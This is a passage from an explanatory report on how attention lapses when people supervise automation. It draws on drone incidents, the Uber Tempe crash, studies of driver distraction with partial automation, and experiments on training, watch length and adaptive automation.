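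The crew were trying to make the drone fly home automatically, but that function requires the drone's position, and the equipment that provides it had just failed. Two people were watching, so the extra observer had already ensured that the crew noticed the problem. They needed the habit of taking manual control at once, which a pilot could practise with satellite positioning switched off. This out-of-the-loop problem occurred in the first moments of the flight, before anyone had time to get bored.

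In June 2023, a pilot was flying a drone by hand near Lincoln when it crossed its geofence and switched to an automated mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual, but changing mode with the throttle low caused a loss of control, and the drone crashed. According to the AAIB, the drone organisation responded by giving up the manual mode. This removes the hazard without requiring pilots to remember anything. The organisation also encouraged standard phrases for communication within the crew.

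An Amazon drone crashed in Michigan in November 2026, but that investigation is still open and can't yet support any conclusion about supervision.

### Pilots' accounts of stepping in

Accident investigators rarely study flights that a pilot saved from an accident. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, a 2025 study from the University of Southampton and a British defence laboratory, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues asked nine drone pilots about such flights. Five served in the Royal Air Force and four worked for commercial organisations. The nine had an average of 527 hours with medium or large drones, which they flew beyond visual line of sight.

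Each pilot described two events during automated flight, neither of which ended in a crash. In one, the pilot decided to step in, and in the other, the system prompted the pilot to do so.

| Pilot decided to step in | Events | System prompted it | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather ahead | 3 | Failed air data sensor | 4 |
| Failure the system hadn't yet reported | 3 | Failed engine or generator | 2 |
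| Mistaken input by the user | 2 | Failed battery or motion sensor | 2 |
| Another aircraft | 1 | Lost communications link | 1 |

The three unreported failures are the best evidence here that attention matters, because in each case the crew dealt with a fault before any warning appeared. An operator who waited for an alarm would have lost the time before the warning, as some of Williams's participants did.

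The pilots told the researchers that continual monitoring was tiring, and that if their monitoring dropped off, it picked up again quickly once something happened. That may well be true of an engine failure, which sets off a warning, but the claim is less reassuring for a wrong altitude setting. The pilots said they could miss such things if they were looking elsewhere, were distracted or had forgotten the earlier value. One pilot mentioned "maybe not fully paying attention" during a low point in the body's daily rhythm.

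Many of the pilots' requests were for better information. Some displays showed only the current reading, so pilots had to remember earlier ones to notice a slow decline, and a warning came only when the reading crossed a limit. The researchers recommend displays that show changes and trends. Pilots also missed hearing the aircraft. Those who had worked as safety pilots near the drone could hear the engine change, which helped them spot and solve problems sooner.

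Poor understanding of the automation was the most common reason the pilots gave for distrusting it. One explained that an automatic speed or height hold can appear to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, which makes the pilot want to take control. Training that explains such behaviour could prevent unnecessary interventions as well as late ones. Grindley and colleagues want it to cover partial and gradual failures, and to teach the signs of trouble instead of a fixed list of emergencies. Bainbridge had recommended something similar for industrial operators. The Southampton team didn't test whether such training works.

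The nine experienced pilots interviewed can't represent everyone who flies a drone. More than half of the interviews were with crews of the Reaper, a military aircraft, and all the pilots were working in a crew during the events they described. A surveyor flying alone, by contrast, has nobody to point out a wrong setting. The pilots were also recalling their own successes, and may have forgotten or left out times when they were slow to notice a problem.

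The researchers counted 215 references by pilots to display indications and 107 to monitoring the system. These counts depend partly on what the pilots were asked. The interview method had no category for tiredness, and the team added one only after pilots brought it up. A second researcher coded about a tenth of the material, with an agreement score of 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Because agreement was only moderate, small differences between the counts mean little.

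### A survey of working pilots

Researchers at Ohio University asked a wider range of pilots about their mishaps in a 2023 survey. They emailed 308 drone pilots and advertised on online forums. They received 153 questionnaires and kept 75 after removing incomplete, hurried and fraudulent ones. Most of these pilots had received safety training, and slightly more than half had witnessed one to five mishaps or near misses.

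The pilots blamed people more than machines, and the human causes they mainly chose were poor situational awareness, bad decisions and lack of skill. Situational awareness means knowing what is happening around the aircraft and what is likely to happen next. A pilot can lose it by looking away or by watching a display that doesn't show the problem. About half of the pilots complained of confusing menus, poor visualisation or too little feedback from the system, so we can't conclude from their answers that inattention alone was to blame.

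The researchers also concluded that following procedures and receiving training might be linked to fewer mishaps, but the evidence for this is very weak. They used a technique that searches for answers that often occur together, and it produced 1,328 "rules". Some of these linked training and safety procedures to having no mishaps, while others linked them to having between one and five.

A rule of this kind can appear even if training has no effect. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 60 of the 75 pilots had training:

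| | Trained | Untrained | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mishaps | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| One or more mishaps | 36 | 9 | 80% |

The rule "pilots with no mishaps are trained" held for 80 per cent of the pilots with no mishaps, and 24 of the 75 pilots (32 per cent) fit it. Both percentages exceed the researchers' thresholds of 50 and 20 per cent. But the mishap rate was 60 per cent among both trained and untrained pilots, and the researchers would have had to compare these two rates to find an effect of training.

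They would also have had to allow for flying time, because someone who flies every day will see more mishaps than someone who flies once a month. Pilots who say they are "extremely likely" to follow procedures may not follow them, and people who take safety seriously may remember or admit to more near misses. The survey is a useful record of what pilots find difficult, but it can't support a claim that training prevents accidents.

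### What accident records leave out

An operator who daydreams for ten minutes while nothing goes wrong leaves no record. Without knowing how common such lapses are, nobody can tell from accidents alone how dangerous they are. Let *a* be the share of accidents that happen during a lapse and *b* the share of flight time that operators spend in one. The accident rate during lapses, compared with the rate the rest of the time, is

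(*a* ÷ *b*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*))

Suppose investigators find that operators weren't paying attention in 40 per cent of accidents. The table shows how the meaning of that figure changes.

| Share of flight time spent in lapses | Accident rate during lapses, compared with the rest of the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times as high |
| 25% | 2 times as high |
| 40% | The same |
| 50% | Two-thirds as high |

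The last row is plausible, since participants in the four-hour simulator experiment were distracted for almost half of it. Even if it were correct, it wouldn't mean that distraction prevents accidents, because operators may look away mostly over empty ground and concentrate near cranes and people, where most collisions happen anyway. A fair comparison would need to match flights by how dangerous they were and include a record of attention on ordinary flights.

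Even accidents may go unrecorded or be reported late. Papua New Guinea's aviation authority heard about the jetty collision nine weeks after it happened, according to Aerossurance. In Britain, police chiefs admitted that safety records for police drones were scattered across "personal drives", with no central collection, DroneXL (2026) reports. The AAIB had received ten notifications about police drones since January 2023 and opened six investigations. Without the total flight hours, that count can't be converted to a rate. Ten events would be one per 1,000 hours if the drones had flown 10,000 hours, but one per 100,000 if they had flown a million.

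The accidents that investigators examine in depth are also unrepresentative. A light show that injures a child in front of a crowd attracts more attention than a survey drone that clips a wall on an empty site. Lapses over empty sites could be common and costly to drone organisations without ever appearing in a published report. The mix of causes in the cases above therefore can't be used to estimate the mix across all drone flying.

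Investigators also know how the flight ended. After a battery fails, a slightly fast discharge looks like a warning the pilot should have caught, but the pilot may have seen similar readings before many safe flights. Similarly, the facts of the Orlando accident fit both a description of one pilot's carelessness and a description of a company's failure to arrange a second check.

An investigator should call an accident a case of inattention only if they can show that a sign of trouble was visible, that the operator had good reason to be looking for it at that moment, and that noticing it would have left time for an action that worked. The second condition comes from Moray and Inagaki's objection to the laboratory studies, that even an ideal observer misses things. The Docklands and Poole accidents don't qualify, because the Docklands pilot saw the trouble and the Poole pilot had too little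 information about it. The Kent crane accident might qualify, depending on where the pilot was looking as the drone approached the crane.

In a drone accident, the hardest thing to establish is usually where the operator was looking. A drone can log its position, its speed and the operator's stick movements, but not the operator's gaze. Investigators of the fatal Uber test-car crash had video of the driver, whereas drone investigators often have to rely on what the operator remembers or is willing to admit.

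## Evidence from people supervising self-driving cars

Test cars can provide the record of attention that drone flights usually lack. Many carry cameras that film the person in the driving seat, so researchers can see where people look on ordinary trips as well as before a crash. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) reports that more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles transmitted eye-tracking data, speed and automation status for a year from February 2022. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled recordings of 364 drivers taking over a total of 16,446 times as the automation switched off. They also list an MIT project that has recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles.

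Most of these cars are only partially automated. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Companies developing fully self-driving cars also employ safety drivers, who watch a test car that drives itself. Like drone operators, both kinds of driver have to monitor a machine but rarely have to intervene.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put it 34 per cent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in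 the last three minutes, and the final look lasted from 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait another second before braking in case of a false alarm, and it didn't warn the driver during that second.

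The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The true figure may be about a second longer, because the board seems to have subtracted the car's full 2.1-second stopping time from the time until impact, but a car braking to a halt covers only half as much ground in that time as it would at full speed. On either calculation, the crash is a clear case of harm from inattention. The woman was visible, the driver's job was to look for people like her, and braking in time would have prevented the crash. None of the civil drone accidents described earlier clearly meets all three conditions.

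The board called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The video shows the distraction more clearly than its cause. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. But investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed earlier video of her, so nobody can tell whether she looked away more over time. She had also put the phone in place before setting off, which looks more like a habit than a lapse during the drive.

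A lack of instruction cannot explain the crash either. Uber's three-week training programme included a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, and it taught drivers to look for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company also banned phones at the wheel and could dismiss anyone who used one, but it rarely checked whether drivers complied. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers usually watched the recordings only after someone had reported a problem, so this count is a poor measure of how common phone use was.

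About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. The second person had logged unusual events on a laptop, and the driver now did that job too, using a tablet. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with different rules.

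| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of recorded video | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Compulsory break | After 4.5 hours at most | After 2 hours |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On |
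| Top speed in tests | 45 miles per hour | 25 miles per hour |

Uber also added training on distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two crew members. The NTSB thought the second person and the camera began to address the failures of oversight, but it reported no measurements of how attentive the new crews were. Because Uber changed so much at once, a better safety record wouldn't show which change had worked.

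A rough calculation suggests that if the chime had sounded in Tempe after the driver had looked away for three seconds, the woman would have been about 59 metres ahead. The car needed about 21 metres to stop, which would have left 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, for the driver to look up, understand and brake. A chime after four seconds would have left less than one second.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its standard emergency braking system switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are the best case for this engineering control.

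### A month with a Volvo

A single crash can't show how attention changes as people get used to automation. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 Boston-area drivers who each borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, partial automation that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers used video to measure how often drivers on major highways did something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

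Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after the first and group C after both. The table shows the percentage of driving time that each group spent on distracting activities.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
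|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but their distraction with it then more than tripled. This looks like complacency developing over a few weeks, but the evidence is weak because these drivers hardly used the system in the second fortnight. Group A's distraction figure of 18.8 per cent comes from about an hour of driving and group B's 24.7 per cent from about 36 minutes, so a single long distraction, such as a meal, could have changed either figure noticeably. The increase was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

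Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, far more than the other groups, and was distracted for about a third of that time from the start. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US research organisation that ran the study with MIT, summarised the results in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The summary states that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, which is true of the second fortnight but not of the first.

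An earlier IIHS article, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reported that drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged at the end of a month as at the start. That result appears to come from an earlier analysis of group A's drivers, so it isn't separate confirmation.

Researchers also trained the groups differently, telling groups A and B mainly what the automation was for and where its limits lay, but emphasising its benefits to group C. The more enthusiastic training may have caused group C's distraction, but group C also had newer software and drove more on highways, either of which could have made the drivers more relaxed. A drone organisation could cheaply test the effect of the training by randomly assigning new operators to one kind or the other.

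### Reminders and how drivers adapt to them

Many cars with partial automation remind drivers to pay attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Tesla's system, Autopilot, switched on.

At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by sensing whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, it added beeps, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

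| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Reminders therefore changed behaviour, though not entirely for the better. Drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they triggered 26 per cent more first-stage reminders. In the seconds around those reminders, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and her co-authors conclude that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the system without being locked out.

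The steering sensor was a crude measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage cases, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. Some drivers used a knee to stop the reminders. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) cites earlier research in which Tesla users moved the wheel to pretend they were paying attention, or even slept while the car drove.

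Lockouts became rarer over the month, so they may deter some people, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show whether drivers would have been even less attentive without them. It also measured behaviour only around the reminders, not over whole trips. The increase in first-stage reminders is good evidence that drivers adapted, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous their driving became.

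A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a steering sensor, but drivers could adapt to the camera too. If the alarm sounds after three seconds of looking away, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for 1 second will never trigger it, despite looking at the phone 71 per cent of the time. To prevent this, the system would also have to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period.

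Even a driver who is looking at the road may not respond to a hazard. In an experiment with 76 drivers, reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers still crashed into an object they were looking at. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it. Monitoring gaze is therefore a poor way to detect drivers who trust the automation too much, though it works well for detecting someone watching television.

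In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023) tried a more demanding measure. Seven people in Sydney took turns as safety drivers over 25 laps of a route. The researchers compared the direction of each driver's head with the positions of nearby pedestrians and vehicles detected by the car's sensors. They classed attention as low on 10 of the laps and thought it declined as people got used to the technology. But their software sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" by comparing them with one another, so "low" doesn't necessarily mean dangerous. A safety driver also matters most when the car's sensors miss something, and this method can't show whether the driver looked at what they missed.

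MIT's *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* is more reassuring. It examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot switched off, found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they noticed and dealt with trouble in time. This shows people can supervise partial automation well enough to handle many difficulties. However, the study looked for trouble at moments when Autopilot switched off, often because the driver had already noticed something. If a driver missed a hazard and nothing went wrong, Autopilot stayed on and the study did not count the episode.

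### How far the comparison with drones holds

In both jobs, failures are rare, phones are within reach, and routes become familiar, all of which encourage inattention. The Tempe driver's 73 uneventful trips resemble a surveyor's many flights over the same roof. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also found that drivers with more trust in the automation monitored it less attentively. The evidence that trust grows over several weeks is weaker, because group C in the Volvo study was distracted from the beginning.

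The Uber driver resembles a professional drone operator more closely than the Volvo and Tesla drivers do. Those drivers were volunteers using a borrowed car for private trips, and no employer could discipline them for eating. Uber could discipline its drivers but seldom checked whether they were following its rules. Its experience is therefore a warning to any drone organisation that relies on a written phone ban.

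Drivers generally have less time to respond than drone operators do. The driver in Tempe had 2 to 4 seconds, which is close to the 4.5 seconds in the earlier cable example, but a drone's battery may take minutes to drain. In their first two weeks, the Volvo drivers in group C spent an average of 19 seconds on each distracting activity while using Pilot Assist. A drone operator distracted for that long would still catch most battery warnings but could easily miss the cable.

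Taking over also takes time. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the cars came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the danger kept growing for about 1.2 seconds on average after the automation switched off. Many of these drivers had begun to act before then, so they had already noticed the problem. A distracted drone operator would need extra time to notice a problem and would then be using unfamiliar manual controls, whereas most drivers steer and brake by hand every day.

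A driver can also be hurt in a crash, while a drone operator is usually out of danger. If fear of injury keeps people attentive, drone operators should be less attentive than drivers, but no one has tested this directly. The Tempe driver faced little danger from a collision with a pedestrian, so her position was more like a drone operator's. Operators may still worry about losing an expensive aircraft or a job.

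Drones have a large advantage over cars because they can usually brake and hover within a few metres. Autopilot's final response to an inattentive driver is to stop the car, which creates a new hazard if the car is in a traffic lane. A drone's software could pause the survey as soon as a camera showed that the operator had looked away for too long, and resume when they looked back. This would turn many dangerous lapses into delays, although frequent pauses would use up battery, and hovering wouldn't help if the drone had lost its position or another aircraft was approaching.

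Such a camera would be harder to design for drones. A driver should mostly look through the windscreen, so a long look down is a fairly reliable sign of inattention. A surveyor in the field has to look at the controller, the drone, the sky and the people below, so an alarm that sounded whenever they looked up from the screen would go off while they were observing properly. Beyond visual line of sight, the operator works mainly from a screen, which makes gaze easier to interpret, but even an operator who never looks away may have less to notice than a driver.

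## Trials of training, breaks, alerts and shared control

Uber introduced several measures at once after the Tempe crash, but experiments can test such measures separately. The training experiments come closest to directly testing whether an employer can make operators miss fewer faults, although the participants supervised simulated machinery instead of drones.

### Warning operators or letting the automation fail

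A drone organisation can tell new operators that obstacle sensors sometimes miss things, or train them in a simulator where the sensors miss something. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared these two methods with 23 engineering students who looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

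The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. One group then trained with an aid that worked perfectly. For the other group, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and an experimenter told the students after each practice run how well they had detected faults. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before its first failure.

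| What went wrong in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had also experienced missing alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm for the 10th fault | 80% missed the fault | 18% missed it |
| No alarm for the 13th fault | 22% missed the fault | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis of the 14th fault | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

A warning alone did little to prepare people for the first missing alarm, but experience helped a great deal. The groups were very small (the percentages represent eight of ten students and two of eleven), but the difference was statistically significant. The experienced students also checked the system more often when no alarm was showing, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

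The second time an alarm failed to sound, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the trained students, because by then they had experienced a failure too. The training therefore helped mainly by letting people experience their first failure safely. Without it, a drone operator might first experience one when the drone reaches a cable.

Students who had experienced missing alarms were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it hadn't checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

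The same Berlin group had earlier done the reverse and given people wrong diagnoses in training. They later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking when it reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues concluded that people come to distrust only the function that failed, so training should include failures of every automated function. A drone course that simulates only the loss of satellite positioning may leave operators trusting the obstacle display as much as before.

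If half of the first failures an operator faced were missing alarms and half were wrong readings, the results above would imply, as a rough estimate, that operators would miss or mishandle 77 per cent of them after a warning alone and 46 per cent after experience of missing alarms. That is a worthwhile improvement, but about four-fifths of the remaining errors would involve wrong readings, which the course omitted.

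### Wrong advice and looking without seeing

Experiencing wrong diagnoses does seem to protect people against later ones. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students with a newer version of the same simulation. They warned all the students to cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one.

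Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20 per cent) followed its wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5 per cent). The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.03), though an exact test gives p ≈ 0.05, close to the usual limit. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, and the others opened 92 per cent. This gap lasted the full two hours, even though trust in the aid partly recovered.

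A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make people more likely to accept a wrong one. Among those with no earlier experience of failure, three of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and six of 22 accepted it after five. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that complacency builds steadily over a session.

The students' errors also show why it's hard to teach people to check. Of the 11 who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped some of the readings. The other five had opened them all, but four of them seem to have looked without properly taking in what they saw. An instructor watching these four would have seen nothing wrong. A drone operator could similarly look at the battery gauge before every turn without noticing that the charge was falling too fast.

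### How long the lesson lasts

Both Berlin experiments tested people on the day they encountered the failure. In a 2016 experiment, researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process and tested them a week later. During training, the automation worked perfectly for some, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. In the test, everyone supervised the process for three hours and encountered both missed faults and misdiagnoses.

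People made far more errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Those who had trained with missed faults were especially prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to worry when the automation reported nothing and to believe it when it reported something. Training had also left the three groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. They may have disappeared because everyone was now experiencing the same failures, rather than because the lesson had faded over the week.

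A week is still short compared with the time an operator spends in the job. At the rough rate of one failure per 1,000 flight hours used earlier, an operator who flies 500 hours a year would meet a failure about once every two years. Half a day in a simulator could give the operator practice with ten failures. Repeating the simulator training every few months seems sensible, but none of these experiments shows how often people need it.

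Bainbridge objected that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system. This training is meant to create some distrust, and the Berlin results suggest that it wouldn't spread much from one function to another. An operator who has seen the obstacle sensors miss a wire wouldn't necessarily start refusing automatic landings. The risk is greater if instructors make the sensors fail far more often than in real life, because operators may then waste attention on checking them.

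### Teaching people when and where to look

Airline pilots have developed their own ways of checking automation. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) collected examples from a survey of 273 pilots at a major airline. Some called out each change of autopilot mode or asked the other pilot to confirm it. Whenever the aircraft changed course, speed or height, one pilot ran through six checks, including timing, track and whether anything needed reprogramming. Others deliberately treated the automation as an untrustworthy colleague.

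A drone organisation could turn such habits into a procedure. For example, the operator might state the battery charge, the wind speed and the position of the nearest person at the end of each survey line. On 300-metre lines flown at 10 metres per second, the checks would come every 30 seconds. That is often enough to catch a draining battery, but a drone can reach a hidden cable between two checks.

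Bhana argues that speaking aloud turns an automatic action into a conscious one. That is plausible, but the survey recorded what pilots said they did and didn't measure whether these habits helped them catch failures. Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing them, and the same may be true of numbers spoken aloud. A stronger procedure would attach a decision to the number. *Building Safer Drone Operations*, a trade article (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026), gives the example of sending the drone home if its battery falls below 30 per cent before the sixth waypoint. The operator still has to check the battery, but doesn't have to decide during the flight how low is too low.

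### Shorter watches

The US Army simulation mentioned earlier shows in the most detail how attention falls during a drone watch. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, put 22 soldiers, who weren't specifically drone operators, in a simulator that the Army uses to train drone crews. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. They did this for two hours with about 4 events a minute and two hours with about 19, with a 15-minute break between them.

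With few events (4 a minute), the soldiers responded correctly to about 92 per cent in the first 15 minutes, 88 per cent in the next 15 and roughly 80 per cent after that, so errors rose from about 5 to 12 every 15 minutes. With many events, they averaged 91 per cent. Their performance didn't clearly get worse on the first day of testing, but it did on the second.

The evidence for this decline is weaker than it appears from the figures. The effect on accuracy was not significant when both workloads were analysed together, and only just significant when the slower condition was analysed alone (p = 0.05). The soldiers had also gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, which may have made regular coffee drinkers less alert than they would be at work.

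If the pattern is right, most of the decline in attention happens in the first half-hour, so cutting a watch from two hours to one helps little. The next table applies the Army figures to different watch lengths. It assumes that each operator returns fully rested and, in the last column, that every changeover leaves the drone unwatched for one minute.

| Length of watch | Events missed, ignoring changeovers | Events missed, with one unwatched minute per changeover |
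|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 13% |
| 60 minutes | 15% | 16% |
| 120 minutes | 17.5% | 18% |

A half-hour watch is best on these assumptions, because changing operators more often loses more attention than it restores. A new operator also needs time to learn where the drone is and what it has been doing. An organisation can avoid most of this disruption by changing operators when the drone lands for a new battery.

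The assumption that a break fully restores attention needs testing. The Army soldiers had a break, but their workload changed at the same time, so the results don't show the effect of the break alone. Kelley and colleagues suggest changing tasks at set intervals, but they didn't test that either.

The researchers tested two other remedies on the second day. One group also had to keep the drone's camera pointed at a target by hand. Another spent five minutes under a bright blue-green light attached to a visor, before the mission and again during the break. A third group had no remedy. Neither remedy had a reliable effect on accuracy, but with two groups of five people and one of ten, only a very large benefit would have been clear. The result justifies running a larger trial but not buying the visor.

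### Fatigue management

Changing operators every half-hour won't help someone who arrived tired. Ley and Carnaroli recommend limits on shift length, compulsory rest, a self-check before each flight, and anonymous reporting so that operators can admit to being tired. They also recommend rest days on long surveys, because tiredness can build up over several days even when each day's hours look reasonable.

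Their main evidence that such measures work is a case study of a company that inspects power lines with drones. The company began tracking schedules, monitoring fatigue as people worked and repeating training on common human errors. Breaches of its scheduling limits then fell by 25 per cent, and "fatigue-driven risk events" fell by 20 per cent. The case study came from SMS Pro, a vendor, and had no comparison group. The fall in breaches shows that managers kept to their scheduling limits more often, but not that operators noticed more faults.

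### A second observer

A second person can catch what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same things. If each person alone misses 20 per cent of events and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. But if half of each person's misses are events that don't appear on the screen they are both watching, and their other lapses are unrelated, both will miss about 11 per cent.

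People may also watch less carefully because someone else is watching. If each starts to miss 45 per cent of events, the pair will miss 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 20 per cent, and the organisation will pay a second salary for no gain. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so this is a realistic possibility.

It should help if one person watches the controller while the other watches the drone, the sky and the ground. When the drone hit the jetty in Papua New Guinea, both crew members had a screen and nobody was acting as observer. The observer also needs authority to stop the flight, because otherwise the operator could ignore a warning about a hazard such as a crane.

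### Handing work back to the operator

Another way to keep people attentive is to make the software do less. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using the kind of flight simulation from the 1993 complacency experiments, in which software monitored the engine. Some participants had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. Others got the task back only if they had been monitoring the automation poorly.

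Both methods improved people's later monitoring of the software. The fixed schedule's success matters most to a small drone organisation, which could copy the schedule without buying sensors. The experiment ran for only about 40 minutes after the ten-minute spell, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through a working day.

Choosing a task to hand back to the operator is harder with a drone, because flying by hand near a building adds danger and may spoil the overlap between photographs. The operator could instead fly a few lines by hand over open ground, or inspect the path ahead and approve each line before the software flies it. An earlier simulator experiment found some evidence that moving tasks between drone operators and software helps with the out-of-the-loop problem.

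Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used brain signals to determine when to hand work back to air traffic controllers. Fourteen professional Italian controllers each supervised two 45-minute simulations of busy traffic around Munich airport. In one, the software handled almost everything. In the other, scalp electrodes measured electrical activity that changes with alertness, and the system adjusted the level of automation every five minutes. If a controller's alertness score had mostly been low, they had to accept new aircraft by hand, deal with conflicts and answer questions about the traffic.

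| | Fixed high automation | Automation adjusted to brain signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |

The differences in average score and in low-vigilance time were statistically significant. The researchers didn't test the fall over time. They also couldn't measure whether controllers caught more problems, because the highly automated system left the controllers almost nothing to do.

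It is also unclear whether the score measures vigilance. The researchers calibrated it by recording each controller during a dull 15-minute task, assuming high vigilance in the first five minutes and low vigilance in the last five. During the first five minutes, they also asked the controller two questions about the traffic. The score may therefore partly reflect whether a controller is busy, and the system raised it by making controllers busier. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner with the adjusted automation, but having to accept aircraft by hand would encourage that however vigilant they were.

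Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they should also have compared their system with one that handed work back at random times. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a simple timer would work as well as the electrodes, and the 1996 experiment makes this a serious possibility. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a neurotechnology company, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

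### Taking work away from a tired operator

Ley and Carnaroli describe a drone-control design from November 2025 that estimates the operator's fatigue and the danger of the flight. Software takes on more of the routine monitoring when the operator seems tired or overloaded, and the operator gets more control when they are fresh and the surroundings are complex. The article gives no results for the design.

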